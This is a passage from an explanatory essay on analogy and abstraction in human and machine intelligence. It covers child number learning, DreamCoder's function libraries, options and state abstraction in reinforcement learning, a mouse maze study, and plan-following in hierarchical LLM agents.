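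The reply is that a learner rarely meets exactly the situation the teacher had in mind. Someone who knows how to build a snow house still has to recognise suitable snow and adapt the design to a slope. Gentner also gives culture a large role, because language supplies many of the relations that people match. Culture may therefore explain how a society comes to have so many good ideas, and analogy may explain how one person applies them.

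Henrich's account predicts that large, well-connected groups should develop better tools than small, isolated ones, even if their members are equally good at analogy. If that is right, much of the difference between building huts and building skyscrapers comes from the group rather than from individual minds.

### No core at all

Many evolutionary psychologists think the mind consists mostly of *modules*, mechanisms that each evolved to solve a particular recurring problem, such as recognising faces or detecting cheats. They argue that a general-purpose mechanism would not solve any problem well.

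Chiappe and MacDonald (2003), in *The Evolution of Domain-General Mechanisms in Intelligence and Learning*, conclude that minds need general mechanisms, including analogy, as well as modules. They accept that modules are ideal for stable problems, but a module can't contain the solution to a problem that an animal's ancestors never faced. Ravens did not evolve with meat hanging from strings, yet some quickly work out how to pull the string up with the beak and hold each loop with a foot. Chiappe and MacDonald add that analogical reasoning depends on working memory, so analogy is important but not basic.

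An argument against a core of intelligence can also start from AI. In *Artificial Intelligence as Strange Intelligence*, Chilson and Schwitzgebel (2026) build on the philosopher Susan Schneider's criticism of the idea that AI must progress along a single scale from narrow to human-level to superhuman. They define intelligence as the capacity to use information to achieve goals in environments. There are countless goals and environments, and any way of weighting them is arbitrary, so one formula might give a system an intelligence of 3.56 while an equally plausible formula would give a very different number.

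They call human intelligence "familiar" and AI "strange", because AI combines superhuman abilities with mistakes that few people would make. For example, an image classifier might confuse a strawberry with a toy poodle. They think such a mistake doesn't disprove the classifier's intelligence, just as optical illusions don't disprove ours.

Differences like these can appear even when people and machines both succeed. *AI has its own style in mathematical proving* (2026) compares AI and human proofs of propositions from Euclid's *Elements* and reports that the two are more likely to differ when the proofs are more complex.

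A 2014 forum post, *The metaphor/myth of general intelligence*, uses invented numbers to show how specialized minds could be more powerful than general ones. If a mind's power is the product of its scores for social, spatial and scientific intelligence, then minds with scores of (10, 10, 10), (20, 20, 5) and (100, 5, 5) have powers of 1,000, 2,000 and 2,500. The post assumes that all three are equally hard to build, so the most lopsided mind gives the most power for the same effort. The result depends entirely on that assumption, which nobody has established.

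Minds may share a mechanism even if no single number can rank them. Muscles contract in the same way in sprinters and archers, yet no single score ranks athletes across all sports. A commenter on the forum post suggests that people learn a new subject by mapping it onto a few kinds of thinking that come naturally to them. Analogy would then be the shared mechanism that links specialised abilities.

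If intelligence has no core, improving a system's skill at analogy should do little for its other abilities, and it should remain hard to predict its skill at one task from its skill at another. Some results fit this view. GPT-4 could finish a pattern of numbers but often failed when the missing number was not at the end, and o3 did far worse on puzzles shown as images than on the same puzzles written as numbers.

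On the other hand, some of the odd weaknesses have turned out to be temporary. Chilson and Schwitzgebel say chatbots struggle with counting, but GPT-5.4 can reliably solve puzzles that require counting through a scrambled alphabet. A much better way to decide the matter would be to test whether training a model on analogies alone improves its performance in unrelated subjects, but nobody seems to have tested this directly.

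### Is there a threshold?

Some people who worry about advanced AI hold almost the opposite view, that a system either has general intelligence or lacks it. They compare it to *Turing completeness*. A Turing-complete machine can run any program given enough time and memory, while a machine that falls slightly short cannot. Similarly, a mind might either be able to keep forming new abstractions and planning with them, or be limited to a fixed set of abstractions.

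This view gives abstraction a central role, but it predicts that once a system crosses the threshold, its abilities will eventually jump in every subject, including ones absent from its training. The core claim does not predict this. If intelligence depends on analogy, progress could be gradual and uneven, because a mind might have good sources of analogies for some subjects and poor ones for others.

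The comparison with Turing completeness is weaker than it seems. Ordinary computers have been Turing complete for decades, apart from their limited memory, without being intelligent. Scores on ARC-AGI-3 rose steeply in 2026, but in several steps, which looks more like rapid improvement than a single sudden change. Supporters of a threshold could answer that the decisive change happens inside the system before it shows in the scores, but this makes their view hard to test.

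*Is "general intelligence" a meaningful concept?* states that generality "admits of degrees", although Yudkowsky and Soares are sometimes associated with the idea of a threshold. It also states that no mature theory of generality exists. It illustrates the difference between shallow and deep learning with two newcomers to a town. Alice memorises the route to each place she needs, while Beth learns a map. Alice may be faster on her usual routes, but Beth can avoid traffic and find her way to places she has never visited.

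Beth's map is both an abstraction and a compressed description of the town. If the town has 100 destinations, Alice would need a route for each of the 4,950 pairs to match what Beth can work out from one map. If Alice memorised enough routes, the two would appear to drive equally well until a road closed. Beth still has to search the map for a route, and she probably got the map from someone else.

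## How are new concepts built on old ones?

Beth's map of the town combines concepts she already had, such as street, corner and north. She can then use the map to form further concepts, such as a shortcut or a part of town to avoid at rush hour. One abstraction can become part of the next, much as small chunks combine into larger ones in Hofstadter's account. Metaphor may be one of the main ways this happens.

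### Time as space

In *Metaphors We Live By* (1980), the linguist George Lakoff and the philosopher Mark Johnson argued that people understand abstract matters largely through concrete ones. For example, people say that a deadline is approaching, or that they have put a bad year behind them. According to Lakoff and Johnson, people use their knowledge of space to think about time, not just to talk about it. Events correspond to places, the future to what is ahead, and the past to what is behind.

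This mapping has two versions. In one, a person travels along a path into the future. In the other, the person stands still and events come towards them. Suppose someone moves next Wednesday's meeting forward two days. In the first version, "forward" means later, so the meeting is now on Friday. In the second, it means closer to the person, so the meeting is now on Monday. The psychologists Lera Boroditsky and Michael Ramscar asked people at an airport which day they thought the meeting was now on. Those who had just got off a plane were more likely to say Friday than those waiting to meet a passenger.

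Moving through space seems to have affected how the passengers thought about time, but this doesn't show that people *need* space to understand time. The flight may only have made them more likely to choose one meaning of an ambiguous word. In 2001, Boroditsky reported a related finding that Mandarin speakers think of time as vertical more readily than English speakers do, because Mandarin often describes earlier events as "up" and later ones as "down". David January and Edward Kako tried six times to reproduce part of this result and failed every time.

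Pinker (2010), in *The cognitive niche*, considers a more basic objection, that such metaphors may be dead. On this view, someone long ago noticed a likeness between time and space, and everyone since has memorised the phrase without thinking about the likeness. He rejects this partly because of children's mistakes. One child asked, "Can I have any reading behind the dinner?" No adult says this, so the child must have extended "behind" from space to time without help. He also mentions experiments in which simple spatial reasoning interfered with people's thoughts about time and possession.

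His other evidence is that people are sometimes reminded of things that share only an abstract structure. For example, a barber who won't cut a man's hair short enough may remind him of his wife, who won't cook his steak long enough. Trench and Minervino's film experiment suggests that most people usually miss such distant similarities, so the children's mistakes are better evidence.

### How foragers could become physicists

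Pinker wants to explain why people can do mathematics, philosophy and law, when our ancestors lived by foraging and had no use for these. The same puzzle led Alfred Russel Wallace, who discovered natural selection independently of Darwin, to conclude that a superior intelligence must have guided human evolution.

Pinker's answer begins with what foragers did need. They had to reason about objects, forces, paths, animals and one another. Yanomamö hunters in the Amazon, for instance, have found an armadillo deep in its burrow by pushing in a knotted vine, twirling it, and listening at the surface for the knot. Pinker thinks that people can apply these older abilities to abstract subjects, through what he calls metaphorical abstraction. English uses the same words for quite different kinds of change:

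- The messenger went from Paris to Istanbul.
- The inheritance went to Fred.
- The light went from green to red.

The metaphor is useful because some of the logic carries over. If a messenger goes from Paris to Istanbul, he is in Istanbul and no longer in Paris. Likewise, if Michael gives Lisa a book, it is hers and no longer his. The logic of force carries over in a similar way. If Rose forced the door open, it would otherwise have stayed shut, and if she forced Sadie to go, Sadie would otherwise have stayed. Pinker points out that an object's position is logically like the value of a variable and a force is like a cause, and variables and causes are the basic elements of scientific thinking.

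The second part of his proposal is combination. Grammar lets people assemble a few familiar words into a vast number of sentences. With ten choices for each word, there are 10²⁰ possible sentences of 20 words. People also combine metaphors. When they talk about "putting ideas into words" and "getting them across", they treat an idea as an object, a message as a container, and communication as sending a parcel.

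This explains how brains like ours can do science, but Pinker admits that people don't take to it readily. Untrained people's ideas about motion resemble medieval physics more than Newton's. To learn chemistry, they have to stop thinking of a substance as having an essence and start thinking of it as tiny objects joined together. People therefore need a great deal of help from teachers and earlier discoveries to learn science through metaphor and combination. Pinker suggests testing his theory by looking for signs of natural selection in genes that affect intelligence, language and social life. Such signs would support his account of how these abilities evolved, but wouldn't show that metaphor makes science possible.

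### Learning what "five" means

Children's first steps in arithmetic offer a better test, because researchers can watch the new concept develop. *Bootstrapping & the origin of concepts* (Carey, 2004) describes two ways infants represent number before they can talk. One is approximate and lets them tell 8 dots from 16, but not 8 from 12. The other keeps track of individual objects, but only up to three. Infants who see three objects go into a box will reach in until they have all three. If they see four go in, they may stop after taking out just one. Neither system can represent a number like fifteen exactly.

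Two-year-olds learn to recite "one, two, three, four, five", but at first the words mean little more to them than "eeny, meeny, miney, mo". They hand over one penny when asked for one, but grab a bunch when asked for two or five. Six to nine months later they learn what "two" means, and some months after that, "three". Then they work out how counting gives the size of a set, instead of slowly learning "four" and "five" in the same way.

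Suppose a child has handed over the wrong number of toys, and an adult asks them to count the toys and correct the number. Children who understand counting add toys if there are too few and remove some if there are too many. Younger children almost always add more, even if they were trying to give four and have just counted six.

Carey suggests that the change begins with "a wild analogy" between two kinds of order:

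- In the list of words, "two" comes right after "one", and "three" comes right after "two".
- Among sets of things, a set of two has one more than a set of one, and a set of three has one more than a set of two.

A child who notices the parallel can guess the general rule that if a number word refers to sets of *n* things, the next word in the list refers to sets of *n* + 1. "Five" then means one more than four, even though the child cannot keep track of five separate objects.

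Carey calls this *bootstrapping*. The child first learns a set of placeholder symbols and their order, and later learns what the symbols mean. Evidence that the symbols matter comes from the Pirahã, an Amazonian people whose language has no count list. Carey reports that the psychologist Peter Gordon found no sign that the Pirahã represent large exact numbers.

Gentner describes the same step as a structure-mapping between symbols and quantities. The memorised list is the source and the sizes of sets are the target. Once "comes right after" is matched to "has one more than", the meaning of "five" follows as a candidate inference, just as the cause of heat flow did in SME. But because these are different relations, SME's strict rule would not match them until both were redescribed as steps in a series.

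### Does the child already need to know the answer?

Rips, Asmuth and Bloomfield (2006), in *Giving the boot to the bootstrap*, imagine twins, Fran and Jan, who can both recite the number words up to "nine" and know what the first three mean. Both infer that the next word means one more. A parent then teaches Jan a system in which the numbers repeat in a cycle, like the hours on a clock. She says "none" for ten cookies, "one" for eleven and "one" again for twenty-one.

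Jan always follows Carey's rule, moving to the next word whenever someone adds a cookie. But she has only ten numbers, and none of them comes first, whereas the ordinary counting numbers have a beginning and no end. So the rule isn't enough to give Fran the concept of the counting numbers. Fran also needs to know that the list goes on without repeating, and Rips and colleagues argue that a child who knows this already has the structure that the rule was supposed to provide.

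The fact that real parents don't teach children to count as Jan does explains only why children end up with the right list, not how they come to understand that it never ends. Defenders of the rule argue more convincingly that it can work if the child starts with a suitable way of representing the sizes of sets. If "one" already means exactly one item to Jan, she cannot also use it for eleven cookies without changing its meaning. This rules out counting in a circle, but she would still have to learn that there is always another number.

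Carey (2008), in *Math Schemata and the Origins of Number Representations*, replies that parts of the mathematical concept, such as the idea of a successor, are already implicit in the way children count. On this view, the analogy makes explicit what the child was already doing.

Other critics think the analogy is circular, because a child would have to understand numbers before matching them to anything. *Refining the role of analogy in Quinean bootstrapping* (2026) answers that an analogy can suggest a hypothesis before the child understands it. A child might line up the count list with steps along a path and wonder whether "next" means "one more", without knowing what the number words are for. In an experiment it describes, young children learned to call objects of decreasing size "Daddy", "Mommy" and "Baby". The labels helped them match objects by relative size, even when a tempting lookalike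 was the wrong match. The children didn't need a deep understanding of size to benefit from the labels.

This seems right about where hypotheses can come from, but it doesn't answer Rips and colleagues' question, because the child still has to learn how the list continues.

Later experiments suggest that the step is also much slower than Carey's account implies. In *Starting small*, Schneider, Pankonin and colleagues (2021) used a task in which an experimenter puts some toy fish in a covered bowl, says how many there are, adds one more, and asks which of two numbers is now correct. In an earlier study with a similar task, children who could already count were right only 67 percent of the time for sets of four and five, compared with 50 percent for guessing. Children can often say that five and one more is six but fail at twenty-five and one more, even though they can recite "twenty-five,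 twenty-six".

Schneider and colleagues found that children can do the task with small, familiar numbers even before they understand counting. They may picture three fish, picture another joining them, and remember the word for what they see, which requires no analogy between the list and the sizes of sets. Children show general knowledge of the rule only at about six, when they have become very strong counters.

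So if children make Carey's analogy, most probably make it later than she proposed, or make it at about three or four but take years to apply it widely. The timing also fits Rips and colleagues' account, since children seem to master the rule only after they have learned a lot about how the list continues.

### A program that extends its own language

It is hard to see which concepts a child used to build a new one. In a computer program, researchers can read the whole construction. Ellis, Wong and colleagues (2020), in *DreamCoder*, describe a system that learns to solve problems by writing short programs. It starts with a few basic operations and keeps a *library* of useful functions that it has made from them. It repeats three steps:

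1. It searches for a program that solves each of its current problems, trying the likeliest first.
2. It looks for parts that its solutions have in common and adds the most useful ones to the library as new functions.
3. It trains a neural network to look at a problem and guess which functions will help. The network practises on old problems and on new ones that DreamCoder makes up by running random programs from its library.

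The second step is where DreamCoder forms abstractions. A function keeps what several programs share and leaves a gap for whatever differs. But a large library takes space, and it slows down the search by adding more functions to try. DreamCoder therefore chooses the library *L* that gives the highest value of:

*P*(*L*) × Π [ *P*(*x* | *p*) × *P*(*p* | *L*) ]

Here *x* is a problem, *p* is the best program for it, and Π means multiplying over all the problems. *P*(*L*) is higher for smaller libraries. *P*(*p* | *L*) is higher for programs that are short when written with that library. For problems with exact answers, *P*(*x* | *p*) is 1 if the program solves the problem and 0 if it does not. Taking negative logarithms turns the probabilities into lengths, so for programs that work, DreamCoder is looking for the smallest value of:

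length of *L* + Σ length of *p* written with *L*

This is the same trade-off as with "lamp fig lamp", where stating a rule was worthwhile only if it saved enough later.

One of DreamCoder's discoveries was *map*, a standard function that does the same thing to every item in a list. Suppose, with invented numbers, that the instructions for going through a list take ten symbols, and the instructions for doubling a number or subtracting one from it take three each. A program that doubles every number in a list then takes 13 symbols, and so does one that subtracts one from every number, for a total of 26. If DreamCoder stores the ten shared symbols as *map*, each program needs only the word "map" and its own three symbols, so the total falls to 10 + 4 + 4 = 18. With only one program, storing *map* would raise the total from 13 to 14, so it wouldn't be worth adding.

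The larger benefit comes with the next problem, say squaring every number. Ten basic operations allow 10¹³ possible programs of 13 symbols. Adding *map* raises the number of operations to 11 but shortens the program to four symbols, which leaves 11⁴, or 14,641, possibilities. If the neural network can narrow each choice to three likely operations, 81 remain.

Real solutions rarely share parts as neatly as this. Two programs can do similar things with different code, so DreamCoder has to rewrite them to expose what they have in common. In the real *map* example, there were about 10¹⁴ ways to rewrite the programs, and Ellis and colleagues devised a compact representation of them all that the computer could construct in minutes. The rewriting serves a similar purpose to the redescription that SME needed before it could match "louder" with "bigger", except that DreamCoder does it itself.

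### What the library adds

DreamCoder learned to sort a list by building each new function on the one before. It first learned to filter a list, then used filtering to find the largest number. It used that function to find the second largest, the third largest and so on, and used the resulting function to sort. The final program calls five functions, and DreamCoder found it in under ten minutes. Written in the original operations, the same program makes 32 calls, and finding it by trying every possibility would take more than 10⁷² years.

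DreamCoder solved 3.7 percent of a set of text-editing problems, such as turning "Grace Hopper" into "G.H.", before learning and 79.6 percent afterwards. This gain comes from the library and the neural network together. To separate their effects, Ellis and colleagues tested versions without one or the other. On two tasks, drawing pictures and building towers of toy blocks, the full system solved nearly 100 percent of new problems, while none of the reduced versions or rival methods passed 60 percent.

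They also tried saving whole solutions instead of the parts that solutions share. The full system did better in every subject, which suggests that abstraction helps in ways that remembering past answers does not. Systems with deeper libraries, in which functions call functions that call others, also tended to solve more problems (correlation 0.79). The version without the neural network also did worse than the full system, so a learner needs to know when to use its abstractions as well as how to make them.

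In another test, DreamCoder learned 93 percent of 60 laws and identities in physics and mathematics from numerical data. In the process, it built the basic operations on vectors and a general pattern for forces that weaken with the square of the distance, which it used for both Newton's law of gravity and Coulomb's law of electric force. The solar system and the atom share this pattern in Gentner's example, but DreamCoder found it by compressing its solutions, without treating one law as the source and the other as the target of an analogy. This is evidence that abstraction is more basic than analogy, at least for this program.

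### Is anything really new?

The philosopher Jerry Fodor argued that nobody can learn a truly new concept, because learning one requires forming a hypothesis about what it means, and people can only do that with concepts they already have. DreamCoder's success doesn't refute him, because its original language could already express the sorting program. But its library made the program practical to find, by cutting the search from 10⁷² years to ten minutes or less.

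In *One is a dot, two is a pair, three is a trend*, Das, Cheyette and colleagues object that models like DreamCoder start with all the basic ingredients of the concepts they will learn. Their own model of how children learn numbers, a recent descendant of this work, starts with the infant's two number systems and a memorised list of number words. Once it has learned the first three words, it can detect that both steps in the list, from "one" to "two" and from "two" to "three", match the addition of one object. Storing that pattern once takes less memory than storing three separate meanings, so compression favours the analogy.

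The pattern fails above four because the system for tracking objects can't track more than that. To get past this limit, the model adds a new kind of number, defined by the number words themselves. "Five" means one more than "four", with no need to picture five things.

*Bootstrapping in a language of thought*, by Piantadosi, Tenenbaum and Goodman, had earlier modelled the child's leap as statistical inference. Das and colleagues say that a later version of that model could make the leap after learning only two words, which children never seem to do. In Das and colleagues' own model, the child needs three words, because two words give only one step, so there is no coincidence to notice. Their model also reproduces the slow progress that Schneider and colleagues describe. At first it adds one to seven by counting up from one, a method so laborious that a child might well give up and guess.

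The prototype is small, and it chooses among 75 possible systems of number concepts that the researchers supplied. Fodor could also reply that the general ability to define one thing in terms of the previous one was there from the start. Das and colleagues agree that this ability was there, but argue that it is hard to use until something in the environment, such as a list of words, suggests how. If they are right, analogy gives people access to concepts they could have had all along rather than creating them from nothing, and this may be all that learning requires.

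### Agents that save their skills

Language models have made it much easier to build a library of functions, because a model can write a useful one without searching through millions of programs. Voyager, an agent from 2023 that plays the building game Minecraft, used GPT-4 to write a short program for each new skill. If the program worked, Voyager saved it with a description and could use it inside later programs. Without the saved skills, its progress levelled off.

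The practice has since spread. In 2025 Anthropic introduced "skills" for its Claude models, which are folders of instructions and programs that a model opens when a task seems to need them. People write many of these skills, however. In the ARC games, Frieder's system and GPT-6 Astra also built collections of their own programs.

These agents usually save a whole program after it works once, whereas DreamCoder saves parts that several solutions share. Saving whole programs did worse in Ellis and colleagues' comparison, but that result may not apply to these agents, because a language model can adapt an old program to a new problem and the simpler system could not. The agents also have no equivalent of DreamCoder's penalty for a large library. As its library grows, an agent may have the right skill and fail to find it, like the students who remembered the general's story but didn't think of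 using it.

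## How does abstraction bring distant goals within reach?

An agent that has saved a skill can use it as a single step in a plan, and plans with fewer steps are far easier to find. This is the simplest argument that abstraction helps agents pursue more complex goals, at least when the goals are complex because they take many steps.

Suppose an agent can choose among ten actions at each of 12 steps, and only one sequence reaches its goal. It may have to try all 10¹² sequences. If it knows three subgoals along the way, one every three steps, it can search for a route to the first subgoal, then from each subgoal to the next until it reaches the goal. Each search takes at most 1,000 tries, so the four together take at most 4,000, which is 250 million times fewer than 10¹².

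This calculation leaves out the work of finding the subgoals. Suppose the agent has only a list of 100 candidates for each one. It has to search three steps ahead from the start and from all 300 candidates, which takes 301,000 tries, still far fewer than the 10¹² needed without subgoals. But if it has no list, every place it can reach in three steps is a candidate. If each sequence leads somewhere different, the total is 10³ + 10⁶ + 10⁹ + 10¹² tries, slightly more than searching without subgoals. Almost all of the saving therefore comes from knowing which few places are worth aiming for.

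Researchers have tried to make agents find their own subgoals. Some methods look for bottlenecks, such as a doorway between two rooms, while others look for places the agent often visits when it succeeds but not when it fails. Both take a lot of exploring, so subgoals, like the functions in DreamCoder's library, save effort overall only if the agent can reuse them.

### Actions that last longer than one step

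In *reinforcement learning*, an agent learns from rewards. At each step it is in some *state*, such as a position in a maze. It takes an action, may receive a reward, and ends up in a new state. Its rule for choosing actions is its *policy*. The *value* of a state is the total reward the agent can expect from that state on, with later rewards counting for less.

In the standard version, every action lasts one step, so an agent planning a trip to another city would have to plan every movement of its fingers as it phoned for a taxi. Sutton, Precup and Singh (1999), in *Between MDPs and semi-MDPs*, introduced longer actions called *options*. An option consists of:

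- the states in which the agent can start it
- a policy to follow while it runs
- a stopping condition, which gives the probability of stopping in each state

For example, an agent can start the option "open the door" only where there is a door. The policy is to reach for the knob, grasp it and turn it, and the option stops when the door is open. An ordinary action is an option that always stops after one step, so a plan can mix long and short options.

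To plan with an option, the agent only has to know where it is likely to end up, how long that will take and what reward it will collect on the way. It can ignore the details of turning the knob. The value of a state is then:

*V*(*s*) = max over *o* of [ *r*(*s*, *o*) + Σ *p*(*s*, *o*, *s*′) × *V*(*s*′) ]

Here *s* is the present state and *o* is an option the agent can start there. *r*(*s*, *o*) is the reward the agent expects to collect while the option runs. The sum covers every state *s*′ in which the option might stop, and *V*(*s*′) is the value of that state. "Max" means the agent picks the option with the highest total.

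The remaining symbol, *p*(*s*, *o*, *s*′), combines the chance of stopping in *s*′ with a penalty for delay:

*p*(*s*, *o*, *s*′) = Σ *γ*^*k* × (probability of stopping in *s*′ after *k* steps)

The sum covers all possible durations *k*, and *γ* is a discount factor between 0 and 1. Suppose *γ* is 0.9 and an option is certain to bring the agent to a doorway in five steps. Then *p* is 0.9⁵, or about 0.59. If being in the doorway is worth 1 and there is no reward on the way, the option is worth about 0.59. If the walk took ten steps, the option would be worth about 0.35.

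Sutton and colleagues tested this in a grid of four rooms joined by doorways. The agent could move one cell at a time, though a third of its moves went in the wrong direction. It also had two options in each room, one for walking to each doorway. The planning method started with the value of the goal and repeatedly updated the values of all the other cells. With single moves, correct values spread from the goal by one cell per update. When the goal was in a doorway, the options spread correct values by a room per update, and the agent had a complete, optimal plan after two updates.

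The options were less useful when the goal was in the middle of a room, because every option ended in a doorway. An agent with only these options could reach the goal only by chance, while walking between doorways. An agent with both options and single moves did well, planning cell by cell until it reached the nearest doorway and room by room after that. So a set of subgoals that suits one goal may suit another poorly, and an agent needs a way to return to finer steps.

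Like DreamCoder's library, options make a route easier to find but don't let an agent reach anything it couldn't reach with single moves. Too many options can slow planning, because the agent has to consider each of them.

### When are two states the same?

If an agent correctly predicts where its options lead and how much reward they bring, a plan made with them will, on average, bring the reward the agent expects. Sutton and colleagues point out that there is generally no such guarantee for an agent that simplifies its *states* by treating several as one.

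*Near Optimal Behavior via Approximate State Abstraction* (Abel, Hershkowitz and Littman, 2017) works out how much an agent can lose by doing this. In the paper, *Q*(*s*, *a*) is the total reward an agent can expect if it takes action *a* in state *s* and then acts as well as possible. The agent may merge two states if, for every action, their *Q* values differ by at most a small amount *ε*.

One example is a grid ten cells high and four cells wide, in which the agent earns rewards only at the top. Moving left or right makes no difference, so all the cells in a row have the same *Q* values. The agent can merge each row into one state and plan with ten states instead of 40, without making the plan worse. If the grid were a million cells wide, the agent would still need only ten states.

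States are rarely so alike. If rewards range from 0 to 1 per step, the most an agent can lose by planning with merged states is:

loss ≤ 2*ε* / (1 − *γ*)²

The proof has three steps:

1. Each merged state averages over states whose values differ by up to *ε*. This error recurs at every later step, with a discount, so the agent's estimates can be wrong by *ε* + *γε* + *γ*²*ε* and so on, which adds up to *ε* / (1 − *γ*).
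2. The agent may overrate a bad action by that much and underrate the best one by the same amount. Choosing the wrong action can therefore cost it up to 2*ε* / (1 − *γ*).
3. It can make such a mistake at every step, which divides the loss by 1 − *γ* once more.

An agent can earn at most 1 / (1 − *γ*), so the bound is useful only if it is below that figure, which requires *ε* to be less than (1 − *γ*) / 2. With *γ* at 0.95, the maximum is 20 and *ε* must be below 0.025. An agent that cares more about the distant future has a higher *γ*, and at 0.99, *ε* must be below 0.005. The further ahead an agent plans, the more alike two states must be for the bound to guarantee that merging them is safe. The bound describes the worst case, though, and the actual loss may be much smaller.

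The method is also circular. To know the *Q* values, the agent must already know how to act as well as possible, which is what it wanted the abstraction for. Abel and colleagues solved each problem before merging its states because they only wanted to show what merging does. They also give a rule that avoids the circularity, in which the agent merges states if each action brings similar immediate rewards and leads to similar places from them. But the guarantee is then far weaker. For 100 states and *γ* at 0.95, it becomes meaningless when *ε* is only about 0.000013.

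David Abel's thesis, *A Theory of Abstraction in Reinforcement Learning* (2022), adds that approximate merging has an advantage over exact merging because an agent can adjust how alike two states must be to be merged. Loosening this standard leaves the agent fewer states to plan with, but can take its plans further from the best possible.

### The missing passport

A traveller plans to take a train to the airport, fly abroad and take a taxi to a hotel. The plan leaves out thousands of details, almost none of which matter. But if the traveller's passport is at home, the plan fails at the airport, because the traveller treated "at the airport with a passport" and "at the airport without one" as the same state.

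The calculation at the start of this section has the same weakness. Four separate searches work only if the way the agent reaches each subgoal makes no difference later. If the fastest route to the door misses the key, an agent whose subgoal is "reach the door" will get there quickly and be stuck.

Abel and colleagues found a failure of this kind in a game in which a taxi must pick up passengers and drive them to their destinations. As they relaxed the standard for merging states, the taxi performed just as well until *ε* passed about 0.02, when its performance collapsed. The taxi earned a reward only for completing the job, and the merged states no longer included information it needed to do so. An agent that couldn't tell whether a passenger was on board, for example, wouldn't know whether to look for one or drive to the destination.

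In a different test, where states were randomly connected and many routes were nearly as good as the best, performance fell gradually instead. A long plan with a single final goal is more like the taxi game. One missing detail can ruin the whole plan, and the agent may not discover the problem until late.

The roboticist George Konidaris and his colleagues argue that an agent's skills determine which details it should keep. A plan works only if each skill can start where the previous one stopped, so the agent's description of the world has to capture when each skill can start and what it changes. Boarding an international flight requires a passport, so a traveller planning a trip has to keep track of the passport but can ignore the colour of the suitcase. A robot that picks up cups by the handle has to track which way the handle is facing, whereas one that only pushes cups along a table may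 not need to.

If Konidaris is right, agents with different skills need different abstractions of a kitchen or an airport, so no single abstraction is best. An agent that learns a new skill may also have to start noticing things it could safely ignore before. But his argument covers only whether a plan can work. The agent would need more details to choose the most efficient or safest of several workable plans.

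### Mice in a loop

Animals can also learn an abstract plan and apply it in new places. In *A cellular basis for mapping behavioural structure*, El-Gaby, Harris and colleagues (2024) trained 13 mice in a maze of nine locations arranged in a three-by-three grid. Water was available at four of them, but only in a fixed order, *a*, *b*, *c*, *d*, and then *a* again. Once a mouse had learned one sequence, the researchers moved the water to four new locations, which the mouse still had to visit in a repeating loop.

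On its first trip round a new loop, a mouse has to find each reward location by exploring. When it reaches the fourth location, *d*, it has never gone from there to the first, *a*, in this sequence. A mouse that has only memorised routes has no reason to go back to *a*, but one that has learned that the fourth reward leads back to the first should go straight there.

Experienced mice did so more often than chance would predict. They took the shortest path to *a* more often from *d* than from *b* or *c*, so they weren't simply returning to *a* whenever they could. They also returned from *d* to *a* more often than to *b* or *c*, which they had not done in their early sequences. A tone sounded whenever a mouse got water at *a*, but leaving it out made no difference in a test with three of the mice.

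This fits the definition of an analogy, though the transfer is near, because the maze and the reward stayed the same. The mice also practiced a great deal, running an average of 335 trials on each of their first ten sequences, and most of them went on to complete 40 sequences. They came to know the next subgoal in a sequence they had never completed, but their final goal remained water.

The researchers recorded neurons in the medial frontal cortex, a region near the front of the brain, in seven of the mice. About 74 percent of the neurons tracked progress towards the next reward. One might be most active soon after the mouse set off, another halfway there, and another just before it arrived. The pattern stretched for long routes, shrank for short ones, and was much the same wherever the water was. The neurons' activity therefore represented progress, such as "halfway to the goal", without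 the distance, direction or place, which makes it a good example of an abstraction.

Many neurons preferred one part of the loop in a given sequence, such as the way to the third reward. But only 24 percent of these preferred the same part when the water moved, and chance alone would give 25 percent. The result is therefore no evidence that these neurons represented positions in the loop.

Instead, many seemed to track how far round the loop the mouse had gone since a particular event. One neuron was active about three-quarters of a loop after the mouse got water at location 6, wherever the other rewards were. El-Gaby and colleagues propose that such neurons form rings, each of which starts from one event:

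1. The mouse gets water at location 6, and activity begins at one point on that location's ring.
2. The activity moves round the ring as the mouse gets closer to each later reward. It depends on this progress and not on time or distance.
3. After four rewards the activity is back where it started, which prompts the mouse to return to location 6.

There are also rings for places the mouse passes between rewards, so together the rings can hold its whole route. To store a new sequence, the brain only has to start the same rings in a different order.

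If this is right, a neuron's activity should predict where the mouse will go much later, and it did. When a neuron was more active than usual at its own point in the loop, the mouse was more likely to return to the event that started its ring, sometimes tens of seconds later. This held even after the researchers accounted for the mouse's choices on the previous ten trips. The neuron's activity at other times did not predict a return.

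The rings explain only part of the data. When the researchers used about five sequences to predict a neuron's behaviour in another sequence, 39 percent of the neurons that preferred one part of the loop behaved as predicted, compared with 25 percent expected by chance. The researchers also only recorded the neurons' activity, whereas the Llama researchers changed the model's activity. The mouse study is good evidence that a brain can represent progress through a plan abstractly, but weaker evidence that these neurons guide the mouse.

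### Do AI agents need a separate planner?

Many AI agents are language models in a harness that lets them act step by step. A *flat* agent looks at the latest result and chooses its next action. A *hierarchical* agent first divides the task into subgoals and then works on each, often with one copy of the model as planner and others as workers. The design in *HiPER* (2026) is close to an option. At every turn, the model decides whether to keep its current subgoal or switch to another, and then chooses an action to advance the chosen subgoal.

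Oota, Herrera and colleagues (2026), in *Do LLM Agents Execute the Plans They Declare?*, compared flat and hierarchical agents built on three language models. The tasks were household chores in a simulated home (ALFWorld), jobs on websites (WebArena and Mind2Web) and repairs to real software (SWE-bench Verified). These are the percentages of tasks completed, with the flat agent's score before each arrow and the hierarchical agent's after it:

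| Tasks | DeepSeek-V4 | Qwen3.6 | Gemma 4 |
|---|---|---|---|
| ALFWorld | 44.0 → 84.0 | 53.5 → 71.4 | 11.2 → 60.0 |
| WebArena | 45.5 → 53.7 | 33.2 → 39.5 | 31.8 → 37.8 |
| SWE-bench Verified | 38.4 → 44.2 | 17.9 → 33.0 | 12.7 → 29.0 |
| Mind2Web | 5.8 → 4.1 | 4.2 → 2.9 | 5.1 → 8.3 |

Subgoals helped a lot with the chores and somewhat with the software. On Mind2Web, two of the three models did slightly better without them. Oota and colleagues also report that agents whose harness enforced a plan outperformed flat agents most on longer tasks, as one would expect from the arithmetic of search.

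When DeepSeek wrote a plan for the chores and then acted as a flat agent with the plan in view, it completed 48 percent of them, barely more than without a plan. It carried out the steps of its plan in order in only 27 percent of attempts, and almost never when the plan had eight or more steps. (The program that checked this agreed only moderately with human judges, though the judges agreed no better with each other.) The hierarchical harness hands out the subgoals one at a time, so it does not rely on the model to follow the plan.

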